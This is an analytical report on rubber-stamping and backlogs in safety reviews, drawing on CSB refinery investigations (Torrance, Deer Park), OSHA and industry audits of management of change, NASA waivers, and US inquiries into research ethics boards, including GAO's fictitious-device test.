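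On 16 February 2015 a turbine on the air side, called the expander, vibrated so badly that the unit switched automatically to standby. The expander wouldn't restart, and managers wanted someone to go inside and look. Normally workers would first have to fit blinds (solid metal plates) in the pipes leading to it, which at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe. When the expander failed in 2012, engineers had written a variance that let people enter with a closed valve at the inlet instead of a blind. That entry went well, so in 2015 a group of managers and maintenance staff decided to reuse the variance.

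Two barriers kept hydrocarbons out of the air side during standby. One was a plug of catalyst that was supposed to build up on top of a closed valve. The other was steam, which kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the neighbouring column, where the hydrocarbons were. In 2012 the engineers had discussed needing both barriers, but the variance they wrote required the valve to be closed and didn't mention the catalyst on top of it. It also set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds per hour, with no analysis to support the number.

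In 2015 one manager asked five others, one at a time, to approve the variance. Nobody held a meeting about whether it was still valid. The unit's condition had changed since 2012, but according to the CSB, none of the managers considered whether it had.

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst plug above the closed valve | Held | Leaked away within minutes |
| Steam through the main feed during the work | About 6,500 pounds per hour | About 7,500 pounds per hour |
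| Pressure in the column | About 4 psi | About 8.5 psi |
| Result | No incident | Explosion |

The valve had been in service for six years, but ExxonMobil had assumed four or five when it estimated the chance of failure. Catalyst had worn a gap of about 16 square inches in the valve. The pressure in the column was high because a worn heat exchanger was leaking light hydrocarbons into the column.

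On the morning of 18 February, steam was blowing out of a flange that workers had opened near the expander, which meant that the valve was leaking and the catalyst plug was gone. A manager's meeting notes from that morning include the question of whether the leaking valve invalidated the variance, but the work went on. A supervisor had the steam turned down so that workers could get near the flange. The reactor was still getting about 18,000 pounds of steam per hour from all feeds, nine times the minimum in the variance, but that was too little to hold back the hydrocarbons. They reached the precipitator and exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries they got while running away. A large piece of debris landed within a few feet of tanks containing hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic.

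The successful entry in 2012 showed only that about 6,500 pounds of steam was enough when the catalyst plug held and the column pressure was low. It didn't show that 2,000 pounds would be enough under any conditions. The managers in 2015 knew that the variance had worked, but the variance didn't list the conditions it had depended on.

Part of checking the old variance would have been quick, because the control room display showed a catalyst level of zero in the reactor. Working out how much steam the unit needed would have been harder, but steam was the only barrier left once the plug had gone.

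The variance may also have discouraged people from asking questions. One operator told the CSB about asking a supervisor whether the steam figure should be a lot higher. The supervisor replied, "No, the engineers have looked at it." Engineers had written the number down, but nobody had analysed it. Without a signed variance, the supervisor would have had a harder time answering.

The variance also didn't cover all of the work. To fit a blind at the expander's outlet, the workers first had to open a flange there, with only control valves holding back steam and hydrocarbons. The refinery's rules did not accept control valves for isolating equipment, so opening the flange needed a separate variance, which ExxonMobil never wrote.

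### Fifteen jobs on one permit

Bundling did more obvious harm at a refinery in Texas. The CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) describes two identical, adjacent sets of equipment that handled hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost at once in high concentrations. On 10 October 2024, one set was running and the other was shut down for maintenance. Contractors had to remove 15 blinds from the shut-down set, and at 8:18 a.m. an operator issued a single permit for all of them.

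The refinery's rules allowed several jobs on one permit if the same worker did them on the same piece of equipment and the isolation, hazards and safeguards were the same. Thirteen of the blinds roughly met the last condition. The other two were in pipes for acid gas, which is about 90 percent hydrogen sulphide. The permit required ordinary respirators for the 13 and supplied air for the two. So the person who filled it in knew that the hazards differed, which should have led to a second permit.

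Because there was only one permit, the operator also walked the crew through the site only once. He showed them that the pipes at the first 13 blinds were empty, but didn't check the last two because he expected to be there when the crew opened them. The permit said "Ops present for each break", but the foreman thought this applied only to the first opening of the morning and that he had verbal permission to carry on. The operator watched the crew remove 12 of the first 13 blinds, left to deal with other work, and went home at the end of his shift.

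At 4:23 p.m., eight hours after the permit was issued, two workers opened a flange on the running equipment, five feet from the one they were supposed to open. About 27,000 pounds of hydrogen sulphide escaped, killing one of the two workers and a contractor from another company who was working downwind.

The CSB concluded that a separate permit for the acid gas blinds would have prevented the accident, because it would have required another walk through the site and made it likely that an operator would be present. That is plausible, but two similar accidents in the same report suggest that a narrower permit is not enough by itself. As the CSB describes them, neither accident involved a permit that bundled jobs with different hazards. At a PBF Energy refinery in California in February 2025, an operator walked through a job to fit a blind and then issued the permit. About two hours later,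 with neither the operator nor the supervisor present, the workers opened the wrong flange. At an Olin plant in Texas that May, the permit was for replacing one rupture disc, a part that bursts to relieve pressure. Operators had emptied the pipes around a different disc, and nobody walked through the job with the workers.

At Deer Park, a second permit would have helped mainly by bringing an operator back just before the dangerous step. It would not have helped if an operator had signed both permits at 8:18 and then gone home.

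The permit was also only one of several things that went wrong. The CSB identifies the main cause as the lack of a reliable way to mark which equipment to open. The tag for the correct blind hung on a railing where the workers didn't see it, and the wrong flange had the kind of lock they had learned to look for. The two pipes looked the same and had no labels. The workers also thought everything around them was shut down, because they had spent the previous days in a unit where all the equipment was shut down.

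Two days before the accident, another crew installed the same 15 blinds under one permit without trouble. Bundling permits usually causes no accident, so it is hard for people to learn from experience that it is dangerous.

### The box for conflicting work

The Deer Park permit also had a section on conflicting work, meaning other jobs close enough to be affected. Contractors from at least 10 companies were working in the sulphur unit next door, and the refinery's own procedure warned that a significant leak could drift into neighbouring units. The permit indicated that someone had reviewed and managed the conflict, but nobody had filled in the separate form that the rules required for that review.

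An operator told the CSB, "That box probably gets checked a lot without people even thinking about it", and admitted not knowing much about this kind of review. A safety specialist at the refinery called it "basically just a checkmark". The form gave no guidance on how to carry out the review.

This is the clearest case of rubber-stamping in the three investigations. If the operator's account is right, the box would have been ticked regardless of how many people were in the unit downwind. The contractor who died downwind was in that unit, about 250 feet from the leak. According to the CSB, a real review could have led the refinery to postpone the job until the maintenance next door was finished, or to do it when fewer people were there.

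Managers had set up permit audits after finding that completed permits didn't match the procedures. But the refinery did not stick to the audits, and operators went on issuing permits without input from their supervisors. Even a simple audit could have shown how many permits had the box ticked but no form attached.

### Were the reviewers overloaded?

None of the three investigations reports how many requests each reviewer handled or how long they spent on each. They are therefore evidence that approvals became perfunctory, but not that a high volume of requests was the reason, although some details are relevant to that question.

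Managers at Williams knew the change was coming, because they had approved the money for the valves the year before. The MOC took five weeks once it began. A technical employee told the CSB that the process used to be fairly long because a folder went from desk to desk, and anyone with a question had to track down the people who had already seen it. A slow process gives people a reason to start work before it finishes. But a folder can spend weeks in people's mailboxes even if nobody has much to review, so the delay isn't good evidence that reviewers were overloaded.

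After the explosion, Williams began reviewing every MOC in a meeting. The employee thought people found hazards much better this way, because one person's question would prompt another's. A meeting probably takes more staff time than passing a folder around. If the meetings did improve the reviews, part of the problem was how people worked together, not just how many hours they had. This is one employee's opinion, and the CSB gives no count of hazards found before and after the change.

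The managers at Torrance were under pressure over a unit that wasn't producing anything. The CSB gives several reasons why ExxonMobil kept the unit on standby instead of fully shutting it down, including that restarting from standby was faster and that the company believed a full shutdown could be more dangerous for workers. These two reasons would have applied even if the variance had been the only request the managers saw that month.

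Deer Park looks the most like overload. The refinery normally has about 1,000 employees and 1,200 contract workers. On the day of the accident, 252 employees were on site with 1,729 contractors and other outside staff, or almost seven outsiders for each employee. The operator who was supposed to watch the dangerous step had other work to do. These facts suggest that operators were busy, but they don't show how many permits each one issued. Following the rule wouldn't have taken much longer, since putting the two acid gas blinds on a separate permit meant one more permit and one more walk. More time alone wouldn't have helped with the conflicting-work review, because operators also needed to be taught how to do it.

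The lack of figures is not evidence that reviewers had plenty of time. Comparing permits from that week with permits from quieter weeks could show whether operators at Deer Park ticked the box without the form more often when they had more permits to issue. If they did it just as often in quiet weeks, extra staff would probably not have solved the problem.

### Culture and discipline

At Williams, the CSB blamed a weak process safety culture (the shared values and habits that affect how people deal with major hazards). At Deer Park, it pointed to poor conduct of operations, meaning that people often departed from written procedures. At Torrance, it put more weight on missing rules and analysis. For example, no procedure specified when a unit on standby had to be shut down.

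Culture explains the Williams case better than a shortage of time does. The failures there spanned 12 years and several tasks, including the MOC, the pre-startup review, the hazard analyses and the tracking of actions, so a few busy months are unlikely to explain them all. Managers also accepted a late MOC and an incomplete form, from which staff could reasonably conclude that timing and completeness didn't matter very much.

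The explanation is partly circular, though. The CSB says a plant's safety culture is determined by the quality of its written safety programmes and how well people carry them out. If so, saying reviewers did a poor job because the culture was weak comes close to saying they did a poor job because people there did a poor job. The explanation is more useful when it rests on something separate from the bad review, such as managers who approve blank answers or stop following their own audit system.

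Culture problems and overload can also be hard to tell apart. The CSB quotes guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that treats difficulty getting every authorisation before a change primarily as a sign of a possible culture problem. The difficulty could equally mean that the plant has too few reviewers. Both may be true, since managers decide how many people review changes and whether work can start without their approval.

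The choice of explanation affects the remedy. The CSB recommended that Williams assess its safety culture regularly and measure the quality of its MOC reviews, among other things. It recommended that ExxonMobil have the person who wrote each variance meet with a process engineer or similar expert, a safety representative and an experienced operator to discuss it before managers see it. An operator at Torrance doubted the steam figure, so such a meeting might well have prevented the explosion. But each meeting would take four people's time, which would lengthen the queue at a plant already short of reviewers.

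## What do audits show about backlogs of change reviews?

Audits are a better guide than accident investigations to how common late or incomplete change reviews are, because auditors also visit plants that are running normally. They check a sample of change files against the rules and the equipment, though their findings contain fewer numbers than one might expect.

### OSHA's refinery inspections

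The largest set of checks began in 2007, two years after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Until then, accidents, complaints or referrals had prompted 73 percent of OSHA's process safety inspections. In its *Petroleum Refinery Process Safety Management National Emphasis Program* (2007), OSHA instead told inspectors to work through a list of refineries in random order, leaving out sites in two of its safety recognition programmes. OSHA had typically found extensive paperwork at refineries but poor implementation, so it asked inspectors to check whether plants followed their own documents. Inspectors used a fixed list of questions and a secret second list that OSHA changed every few weeks.

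Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, gives the number of citations, which are formal notices that an employer has broken a rule:

| Part of the process safety rule | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting and maintaining equipment | 198 | 19.5% |
| Drawings and other safety information | 177 | 17.4% |
| Operating procedures | 174 | 17.1% |
| Process hazard analysis | 168 | 16.5% |
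| Management of change | 92 | 9.0% |
| Everything else | 208 | 20.5% |

Of the 92 MOC citations, 39 were for failing to establish or implement an MOC procedure. Many of the 39 probably went to refineries that had a procedure but didn't use it, because most of the examples in OSHA's account of the programme are single changes made without an MOC. For instance, one refinery changed how often it inspected its pipes, and another changed its procedure for adding methanol to a tank by hand.

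The management-of-change citations are mainly evidence of missing reviews, and the clearest signs of a backlog are in other findings. Inspectors issued 52 citations for failing to deal with the findings of hazard analyses, and in many cases the recommendations were more than five years old. Another 37 citations were for missing or incorrect piping diagrams. OSHA also found temporary changes that had no time limit and others that had stayed in place past their limit.

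OSHA counted violations but not the changes its inspectors examined, so none of these figures is a failure rate. Inspections found 11.2 violations on average, which implies roughly 90 or more inspections and at most about one MOC citation per inspection. At a refinery that makes 1,000 changes a year, one citation could mean that one change skipped review, or that a hundred did and inspectors found only one.

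### One change from request to closure

*Managing Change* (2021), a white paper from Operational Sustainability, which sells MOC software, estimates that a typical petrochemical plant or refinery generates 200 to 2,000 MOCs a year. It treats a count of only 50 at a mid-sized refinery as a warning that people are making changes without reporting them. It gives no data for either figure. *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) reports a count at the top of that range for Irving Oil's refinery in New Brunswick, Canada, which generated about 500 MOCs a quarter, or eight every working day. The paper, written by two consultants and two people who worked for Irving, describes what went wrong at each step of the refinery's procedure.

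Suppose an engineer there wants to add a pressure gauge to a vessel.

An engineer files a change request and waits for approval to do further work on it. Calling the change an emergency gets a faster answer, and some Irving staff did this for changes that weren't emergencies. Once work on such a change has begun, staff find it hard to stop.

The first approver decides whether the gauge needs a formal risk assessment. Irving had too few people trained to lead these assessments, so it hired consultants. Approvers often didn't use the checklist that would have shown an assessment was necessary, so the queue for assessments was shorter than it should have been.

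**Specialist review.** The request then goes to reviewers from some of 28 disciplines. Certain experts had to review most of the refinery's MOCs, and Tew and colleagues say this overload can cause both rubber-stamping and a backlog. They don't say how many requests each expert handled, but an expert who had to review half of them would get about four a day, which would fill the working day at two hours each. Some staff also avoided sending requests to people who might object.

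Before final approval, the engineer should turn the reviewers' comments into a list of actions, and the final approver should read both the comments and the list. Irving's approvers often read neither. They sometimes approved changes that had no action list. They also approved many changes that a reviewer had marked as an intolerable risk, without an adequate record of how the engineer would reduce that risk. Some of those risks may have been under control without anyone recording it, but approving a change despite a warning in its file is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. The problem isn't limited to Irving. *Auditing MOC* (2018), the abstract of a talk at a chemical engineering conference, lists specialists' comments that never become tracked actions among the faults that auditors find across a range of operations.

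Before anyone uses the gauge, a pre-startup safety review should confirm that it matches the approved design. Some engineers at Irving didn't know about this review or chose to skip it.

Once a new gauge is working, someone still has to close the change by adding the gauge to the drawings, operating procedure, training guides and maintenance schedule. At the Irving refinery, nobody had assigned these tasks for most changes, so the tracking software could not track them. Temporary changes also stayed in place long after they expired. The refinery published how many had expired, but not how late they were.

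Backlogs can form at any of these steps, but people notice them much more before start-up. Before the gauge is approved, the engineer who wants it will chase the reviewers. Once it is running, nobody is waiting for the drawing, so unfinished work can pile up for years without a complaint.

Other plants have similar trouble after approval. Laughland, a consultant at ABB, summarises reviews of five sites. At four of them, the recommendations included better ways to track or close changes and their follow-up actions. For example, a gas terminal needed a system for tracking actions, and a refinery needed time limits for temporary changes and a formal way to close an MOC.

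This also helps explain why none of these audits gives the share of MOCs that were overdue. Irving had no deadline for closing permanent changes, so none of them could count as overdue.

### How unfinished paperwork harms later reviews

Reviewers usually start with the drawings to see how a new valve will affect a vessel. If an earlier change put a valve between the vessel and its relief valve, but nobody updated the drawing, the vessel will look protected when it may not be. OSHA warns that outdated diagrams can also mislead people who analyze hazards, write work permits or install equipment.

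A rule from queueing theory called Little's law gives the number of changes missing from the drawings at any time:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of changes a year that affect a drawing, and $W$ is the average time in years before someone updates the drawing. Operational Sustainability says many companies aim to update their safety information within 90 days, but that drawings sometimes take two or three years. If a plant makes 500 such changes a year, a 90-day delay leaves about 125 missing from the drawings, and a two-year delay leaves 1,000.

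Suppose the plant has 2,000 drawings, each change affects one at random, and a reviewer consults five. The chance that at least one of the five is out of date is about $1 - e^{-5L/2000}$, which is 27 percent with the 90-day delay and 92 percent with the two-year delay.

These inputs are made up, and the real risk could be lower or higher. Many of the changes missing from the drawings would be irrelevant to the reviewer's question, and a careful reviewer may find a marked-up copy. But people tend to keep modifying the same parts of a plant, so the outdated drawings are likely to be the ones reviewers need most.

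Temporary changes cause the same problem even when nobody is late. According to Tew and colleagues, plants often don't update the drawings for a temporary change, although the change may last six months or a year. Anyone who reviews a second change during that time may not know about the first.

Reviewers who have learned not to trust the drawings can inspect the equipment themselves, which makes the review better but longer. If this adds half an hour to a two-hour review, a team with 40 hours a month for reviews can handle 16 requests instead of 20. A backlog of changes awaiting closure can therefore create a backlog of new requests awaiting review.

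### Overdue actions at BP and old waivers at NASA

After the Texas City explosion, BP set up a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP often fixed safety problems promptly but sometimes did not finish fixing them. Auditors kept finding the same problems, especially overdue equipment inspections and tests. The audits concentrated on whether BP had the management systems that the law required, and the panel saw little sign that BP used the audits to check whether those systems worked.

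The panel also thought that BP's head office had overloaded refinery staff with initiatives, and that this may have made the refineries less safe. This gives some support to the idea that overload harms safety work, but it concerns refinery staff in general, not people who review changes. The panel's technical consultants didn't try to measure how common each problem was, and once they judged one area deficient, they moved on to the next.

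NASA left many old approvals in the space shuttle program unreviewed for years. It kept a list of parts whose failure could be dangerous, and when it couldn't redesign or replace one, managers could sign a waiver to fly with it anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew, counted 4,222 items on the list whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than 36 percent of the waivers (at least 1,160) had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board saw this as a sign that NASA wasn't keeping track of how the risks had changed.

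Kelly (2005) reports in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* that a two-year review after the accident reduced the number of waivers across all shuttle systems from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the waivers removed were duplicates or covered parts that NASA had redesigned or no longer flew. The size of the backlog had therefore exaggerated the danger. But the clutter was also dangerous, because a manager who picked waivers at random would have had to read about 12 to find one that still applied.

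### Does a large backlog mean that reviews are bad?

None of these audits and papers compares the size of a plant's backlog with the quality of its reviews or its accident record. Tew and colleagues say that overloaded experts may rubber-stamp changes, but offer no measurements. Operational Sustainability says that lost MOCs and late drawings have contributed to incidents, but names none. Laughland searched a European database of 891 accidents and near misses reported since 1979 and found only four explicitly related to MOC, all of them cases where nobody had used an MOC. Laughland found the low number hard to believe and judged the entries to be generally very poor. If accident reports rarely mention MOC, they can't show whether backlogs make accidents more likely.

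Audits also find late work more easily than bad judgement. A computer can list every expired temporary change in seconds, but a qualified engineer has to re-examine a change to find out whether the reviewer missed a hazard. According to *Auditing MOC*, companies' own quality checks often verify only that people ticked certain boxes at the right time. These checks therefore probably undercount poor reviews. A backlog can also shrink without the work improving. Laughland mentions a company that cut its count of incomplete MOCs from 120 to zero, which could mean that staff finished the work or only that they closed the files. At Williams, managers closed an action while one of the two reboilers still had no protection.

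Audits can fall behind as well. Laughland recommended more frequent audits at one site because of the number of MOCs it processed, and the permit audits at Deer Park lapsed altogether.

The choice of sites probably makes the problem look worse than it is at a typical plant. Of Laughland's five sites, two asked for a review voluntarily, two asked after an insurer raised concerns, and one had just had a serious incident. OSHA's programme covered refineries much more evenly, but refining had more fatal or catastrophic chemical releases than any other industry. The programme also left out sites that OSHA had recognised for good safety management, so it is a poor guide even to the average refinery.

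Several authors earn money by improving MOC systems, which gives them a reason to emphasise failures. This incentive matters most for Operational Sustainability's estimates, because nobody can check them. The Irving paper is more credible, since two of its authors were describing their own employer's failings in public.

Even with perfect data, a backlog would be hard to interpret. A long queue before approval may only mean that reviewers are taking the time they need. Unfinished work after start-up is harder to excuse, because the new equipment is already running, but it may have little to do with workload. Irving concluded that its old paper system had failed because it lacked accountability and enforcement. Weak enforcement could cause both late paperwork and careless reviews, even if reviewers had plenty of time.

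Comparing busy weeks with quiet ones, as with the Deer Park permits, would separate these explanations better than any of the audits did. An outside engineer could check one expert's reviews for missed hazards without knowing which weeks they came from. The expert and the plant's management would be the same in both groups, so a higher rate of missed hazards in busy weeks would be much better evidence that workload was the cause.

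## What happened when research ethics and biosafety committees were overloaded?

Investigators and auditors of change approvals at chemical plants rarely recorded each reviewer's workload, but officials did measure some of the workload of research ethics boards. June Gibbs Brown, the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published *A Time for Reform*, the main report of an inquiry into institutional review boards (IRBs), in June 1998. Brown concluded that the boards had too much to review, did it too quickly and lacked some of the expertise they needed.

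### Ninety-one items in two and a half hours

Brown's staff visited boards at six large academic health centres, gathered data from representatives of about 75 boards and sat in on meetings. At the centres they visited, new studies needing review had increased by an average of 42 percent in five years, while many boards' staff and budgets had stayed the same. A board reviewing 42 percent more studies in the same hours would have about 30 percent less time for each one.

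Some of these boards were reviewing more than 2,000 protocols a year, which was unusual even for big institutions. A companion report, *Their Role in Reviewing Approved Research* (1998), cites a survey in which boards at academic health centres reviewed an average of 297 proposals a year, and 10 percent of the boards reviewed between 1,000 and 2,500.

Recent meetings at the centres typically lasted about two and a half hours. The average agenda looked like this:

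| Item | Number per meeting |
|---|---|
| Initial reviews of new studies | 18 |
| Expedited reviews | 9 |
| Amendments to approved studies | 43 |
| Reports of harm to participants | 21 |
| Total | 91 |

That works out at about 1.6 minutes per item, but a board would probably have spent longer than that on each new drug trial. One member can approve an expedited review alone, so the full board may have spent little time on those nine. Many amendments were minor. If a board spent half a minute on each amendment and each report of harm, and no time on the expedited reviews, it would have had about six and a half minutes for each new study.

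Members also read files before they meet. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* reports that the average committee handled 39 protocols, 39 revisions and 37 amendments a year, and that its experts spent about 453 hours on them outside meetings. That is roughly four hours per item. Those committees had far fewer cases than the American centres, though, and Brown's staff did not measure how long American members spent reading.

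Even so, six and a half minutes is very little time for a group to discuss whether volunteers should take an untested drug. Some boards may have had less. In 1996 GAO reported that some boards had so many studies that they could spend only one or two minutes on each. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found one board that considered up to 200 proposals and ongoing studies at one meeting.

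The Applied Research Ethics National Association and an association of American medical colleges both complained that some of Brown's wording was unduly alarmist and went further than the methods justified. Their criticism of the methods was fair, since Brown did not audit any boards or re-examine studies they had approved. Brown also did not claim that research was harming large numbers of people. The consumer group Public Citizen complained instead that the investigation should have gone further. The inquiry is good evidence that boards were in a hurry, but it can't show how many dangerous studies they approved as a result.

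### How boards got through the agenda

Many boards assigned each study to one or a few members, who read it closely and summarised it for the rest. At some boards, the other members said little or nothing about a study unless an assigned reader raised a concern.

Dividing studies among members can be a sensible way to use limited time. Suppose 15 members each have two hours to prepare for a meeting with 18 new studies. If everyone reads everything, each member can spend less than seven minutes on a study. If they divide up the studies, each study gets 100 minutes on average from one person, who is much more likely to notice a mistake in the dosing schedule on page 60.

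Relying on one assigned reader deprives the board of its members' different perspectives. Federal rules require scientists, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution because they may notice different problems. If the assigned reader is a cardiologist, the others are voting on a cardiologist's summary, which probably omits any risk the cardiologist overlooked. A unanimous vote of 15 people can then amount to one person's opinion. Boards already had few outsiders, often only one or two among 15 to 20 members.

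Board members and researchers told GAO that boards also spent a good portion of their meetings on the wording of consent forms, at the expense of research design. This is understandable, since noticing that a trial has the wrong control group takes more expertise than fixing a confusing sentence. But consent forms are only part of how volunteers learn about risks. Mark Yessian, who directed the inquiry, told Congress in *A System of Protections Still in Need of Reform* (1999) that boards edited forms of up to 20 pages but knew little about what researchers said to volunteers.

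Many boards lacked members who understood newer techniques such as genetic testing, and outside consultants were expensive and slowed reviews down. More time would not have solved all of the boards' problems, because reviewers who don't know what to look for can miss a hazard even in a long review.

### Checking studies after approval

Federal rules require boards to review most ongoing studies at least once a year. Boards that were short of time often cut back on these reviews first. At one meeting that Brown's staff attended, the board approved several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes. One board member described checking the summaries during the meeting for patient deaths and generally asking no questions if there were none.

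That habit is close to rubber-stamping, because it would let through almost any problem short of a death. In an earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, the Inspector General's office found that researchers had implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved. Another study had continued for six weeks after the board suspended it.

A more careful reading of the annual report might not have revealed either problem, because boards relied on researchers to report their own departures from the plan. Board members seldom visited research sites, partly because of their workload, since a visit takes much longer than reading a form. Some members also regarded annual review as a pointless repeat of the first review, and one told Brown's staff, "we are not watchdogs". People who think this way may not use extra time to check on researchers.

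Boards also had to review large numbers of reports of harm. Companies that ran trials at many sites sent every board a report whenever a participant at any site had a serious and unexpected reaction, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. One board was getting about 200 a month. An official at another counted 53 reports that members had reviewed at their last two meetings, none of which had led to any change.

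This could mean that the board was accepting the reports without scrutiny, or that few of them called for action. If one report in 20 had deserved a change, a perfect reviewer would still have found nothing to change in 53 reports about 7 percent of the time. If one in 100 had, the chance would have been 59 percent.

Worse, the reports seldom gave the number of people in the trial. Three heart attacks among 30 participants would be alarming, but three among 3,000 might be fewer than doctors would expect without the drug. Many large trials had a separate monitoring board that saw all the data and could tell the difference, but these boards rarely shared what they knew with IRBs. Hiring more IRB members would have helped little, because they would have read the same uninformative reports. In June 1999 NIH began requiring monitoring boards on its own trials to send summaries to the IRBs, which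 probably did more good than extra reading time would have.

### Boards with few studies

In *Final Report on Low-Volume Institutional Review Boards*, Brown (1998) found most of the same weaknesses at boards with few studies, which suggests that volume was not the whole problem. The 12 hospital boards he described reviewed between 5 and 124 new studies a year, with a median of 44, and their caseloads had grown only slightly. Like high-volume boards, they spent little of their meeting time on continuing review and approved more than 80 percent of ongoing studies as submitted.

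The comparison has limits. Many of the small boards had less than one full-time employee, so even 44 studies may have overloaded them. The similar approval rates don't show that the two kinds of board were equally good at spotting danger. Brown's staff also found the 12 boards through people who had helped with the earlier inquiry, rather than selecting them at random.

Some experts told Brown that board members who see very few protocols never develop a sense of how risky one is compared with others. One consultant watched a low-volume board review a gene therapy study without discussing ethical issues the consultant considered controversial. Cutting a reviewer's caseload may therefore improve reviews only up to a point.

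### Animal and biosafety committees

Committees can also make unreliable decisions even when their workload hasn't grown. For a 2001 paper in *Science*, Plous and Herzog had a second animal care committee review each of 150 protocols that another committee had already judged. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. Chance agreement can still be frequent, since two committees that each approve 80 percent of protocols at random will make the same decision 68 percent of the time.

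If both committees had been responding to the same strengths and weaknesses, they would have agreed more often than expected by chance. The result doesn't show which committee was right, and the first may have known things about a laboratory that were not in the file. But it is a reason not to assume that reviewers will make good decisions once their workload is reduced.

Biosafety committees review some lower-risk experiments only after the work has started, so a committee could fall six months behind on these reviews without delaying anyone, and its overload could go unnoticed. For experiments that need approval first, a busy committee has to choose between delaying the work and rushing the review, as a busy IRB does. The Inspector General and GAO studied human-subject boards, so applying their findings to biosafety committees is an extrapolation.

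### What changed after the warning

In April 2000 the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000) compared the government's response with Brown's recommendations. By then an 18-year-old had died in a gene transfer trial, and Congress had held two hearings on the boards. The biggest change was in enforcement:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| On-site investigations by the HHS office for research protections | 1 (April 1997 to May 1998) | 10 (June 1998 to March 2000) |
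| Routine FDA inspections of boards | 213 (fiscal 1997) | 336 (fiscal 1999) |

The HHS office also reviewed documents from more than 140 other institutions and made seven institutions, including Duke University Medical Center, suspend some or all of their federally funded research. According to Yessian, many board representatives said their institutions had since given them more support and resources.

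The Inspector General's office saw minimal progress on workload. The government had not worked out how many staff a board needed, and grants did not yet include extra money for review. Many of the proposed reforms would have changed the Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by 17 federal agencies, and all 17 had to agree to any change.

Enforcement can also add to the load. In 1995 the HHS office sent boards a letter insisting that annual reviews be "substantive and meaningful". Boards gave annual reviews more attention afterwards, but Brown found that they concentrated on procedural requirements, such as the deadline. A board that could lose its institution's research funding over a late review has good reason to finish every review on time, even if that means doing each one badly. In the 2000 report the HHS Office of Inspector General complained that boards still had to give too much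 attention to reviews that might not protect anyone.

### The fictitious device

The most direct evidence of what boards missed comes from an undercover test in which GAO sent three independent boards a protocol for an invented device. According to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the device was supposed to help women heal after surgery. The investigators, who had no medical expertise, invented its specifications and made it resemble several of FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. They also made up a researcher with a fake CV and medical licence, and falsely stated that FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

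Independent boards are separate from the institution doing the research, and many are businesses that charge for reviews. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board that approved the protocol as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast's members voted 7 to 0 in favour, and the minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The members never saw the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned, but they asked the company to rewrite the consent form at a fifth-grade reading level.

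Coast's request to rewrite the form shows that somebody there had read at least part of the file. But the board's members improved the description of the device without finding out whether it was safe or whether it existed. A search of FDA's public database would have found no record of the clearance.

The other two boards did much better. One asked for the animal results, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. Their questions were so thorough that the investigators gave up. An employee of one board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing they had ever seen there. But none of the three boards questioned the fake licence, so even the two that spotted the medical hazards could easily be deceived about who was doing the research.

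Kutz does not report how many studies Coast was reviewing or how long it spent on this one, so the test cannot show that overload caused the mistake. Financial incentives could also explain it, since Coast advertised the speed of its reviews and a board that earns fees from the companies it reviews may not want a reputation for being difficult. The investigators also chose boards with relatively light paperwork requirements, which may have made approval more likely than at a typical board.

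In another part of the investigation, GAO set up a fake review board with a website and a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials of invasive surgery. GAO also registered the board with HHS and named it in an application for an assurance, a document researchers need to receive federal funding. HHS approved the application.

The HHS office had three employees to review about 300 registrations and 300 applications for assurances every month. If they had done nothing else, they could have spent about 48 minutes on each. Overload seems to have been only part of the reason the office didn't check more. Its director said that judging the listed boards properly would require more staff, but HHS officials also told GAO that further checks wouldn't be worthwhile even with more resources. They thought that anyone submitting false information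 would probably be caught later, when applying for money. Relying on a later approval was a mistake here, because one of the boards that rejected the fictitious device said that the HHS assurance number on the company's website had made the company look credible.

### Inspecting the boards

More than a decade later, GAO found that inspectors rarely visited review boards. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, FDA each year inspected about 13 percent of the organisations that run boards, or each organisation roughly once every eight years. The HHS Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), successor to the earlier HHS office, averaged about seven inspections a year among more than 1,600 organisations, a rate at which visiting them all would take over two centuries.

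The two agencies had split the same problem in different ways. FDA made many short inspections, and OHRP made a few long ones.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, 2010 to 2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Inspectors per visit | One or more | 8 to 10 |
| Studies examined per visit | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Attends board meetings | Not listed among its checks | Yes, 1 or 2 |

If 3 percent of a board's approvals were mistakes, a random sample of three studies would include at least one mistake only 9 percent of the time. A sample of 40 would include at least one about 70 percent of the time. The inspectors, who mainly check compliance, would still have to recognise the mistake. The most common problems in FDA's warning letters and similar notices were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

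FDA put 4 percent of its inspections in its most serious category, while 52 percent of OHRP's routine inspections found that a board had broken the rules. FDA's figure leaves out less serious violations, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the agencies. Still, OHRP probably did find more, because it had ten people who spent longer and read ten times as many files.

Regulators also had poor information about which boards were busy. Boards report how many studies they review to a federal register, but 96 organisations had entered the same number for every board they ran. One organisation with eight boards entered the combined total for each, so each board looked eight times as busy as their true average. OHRP did not check the figures. The official workload numbers may therefore be badly wrong, which would undermine any attempt to use them to link workload to mistakes.

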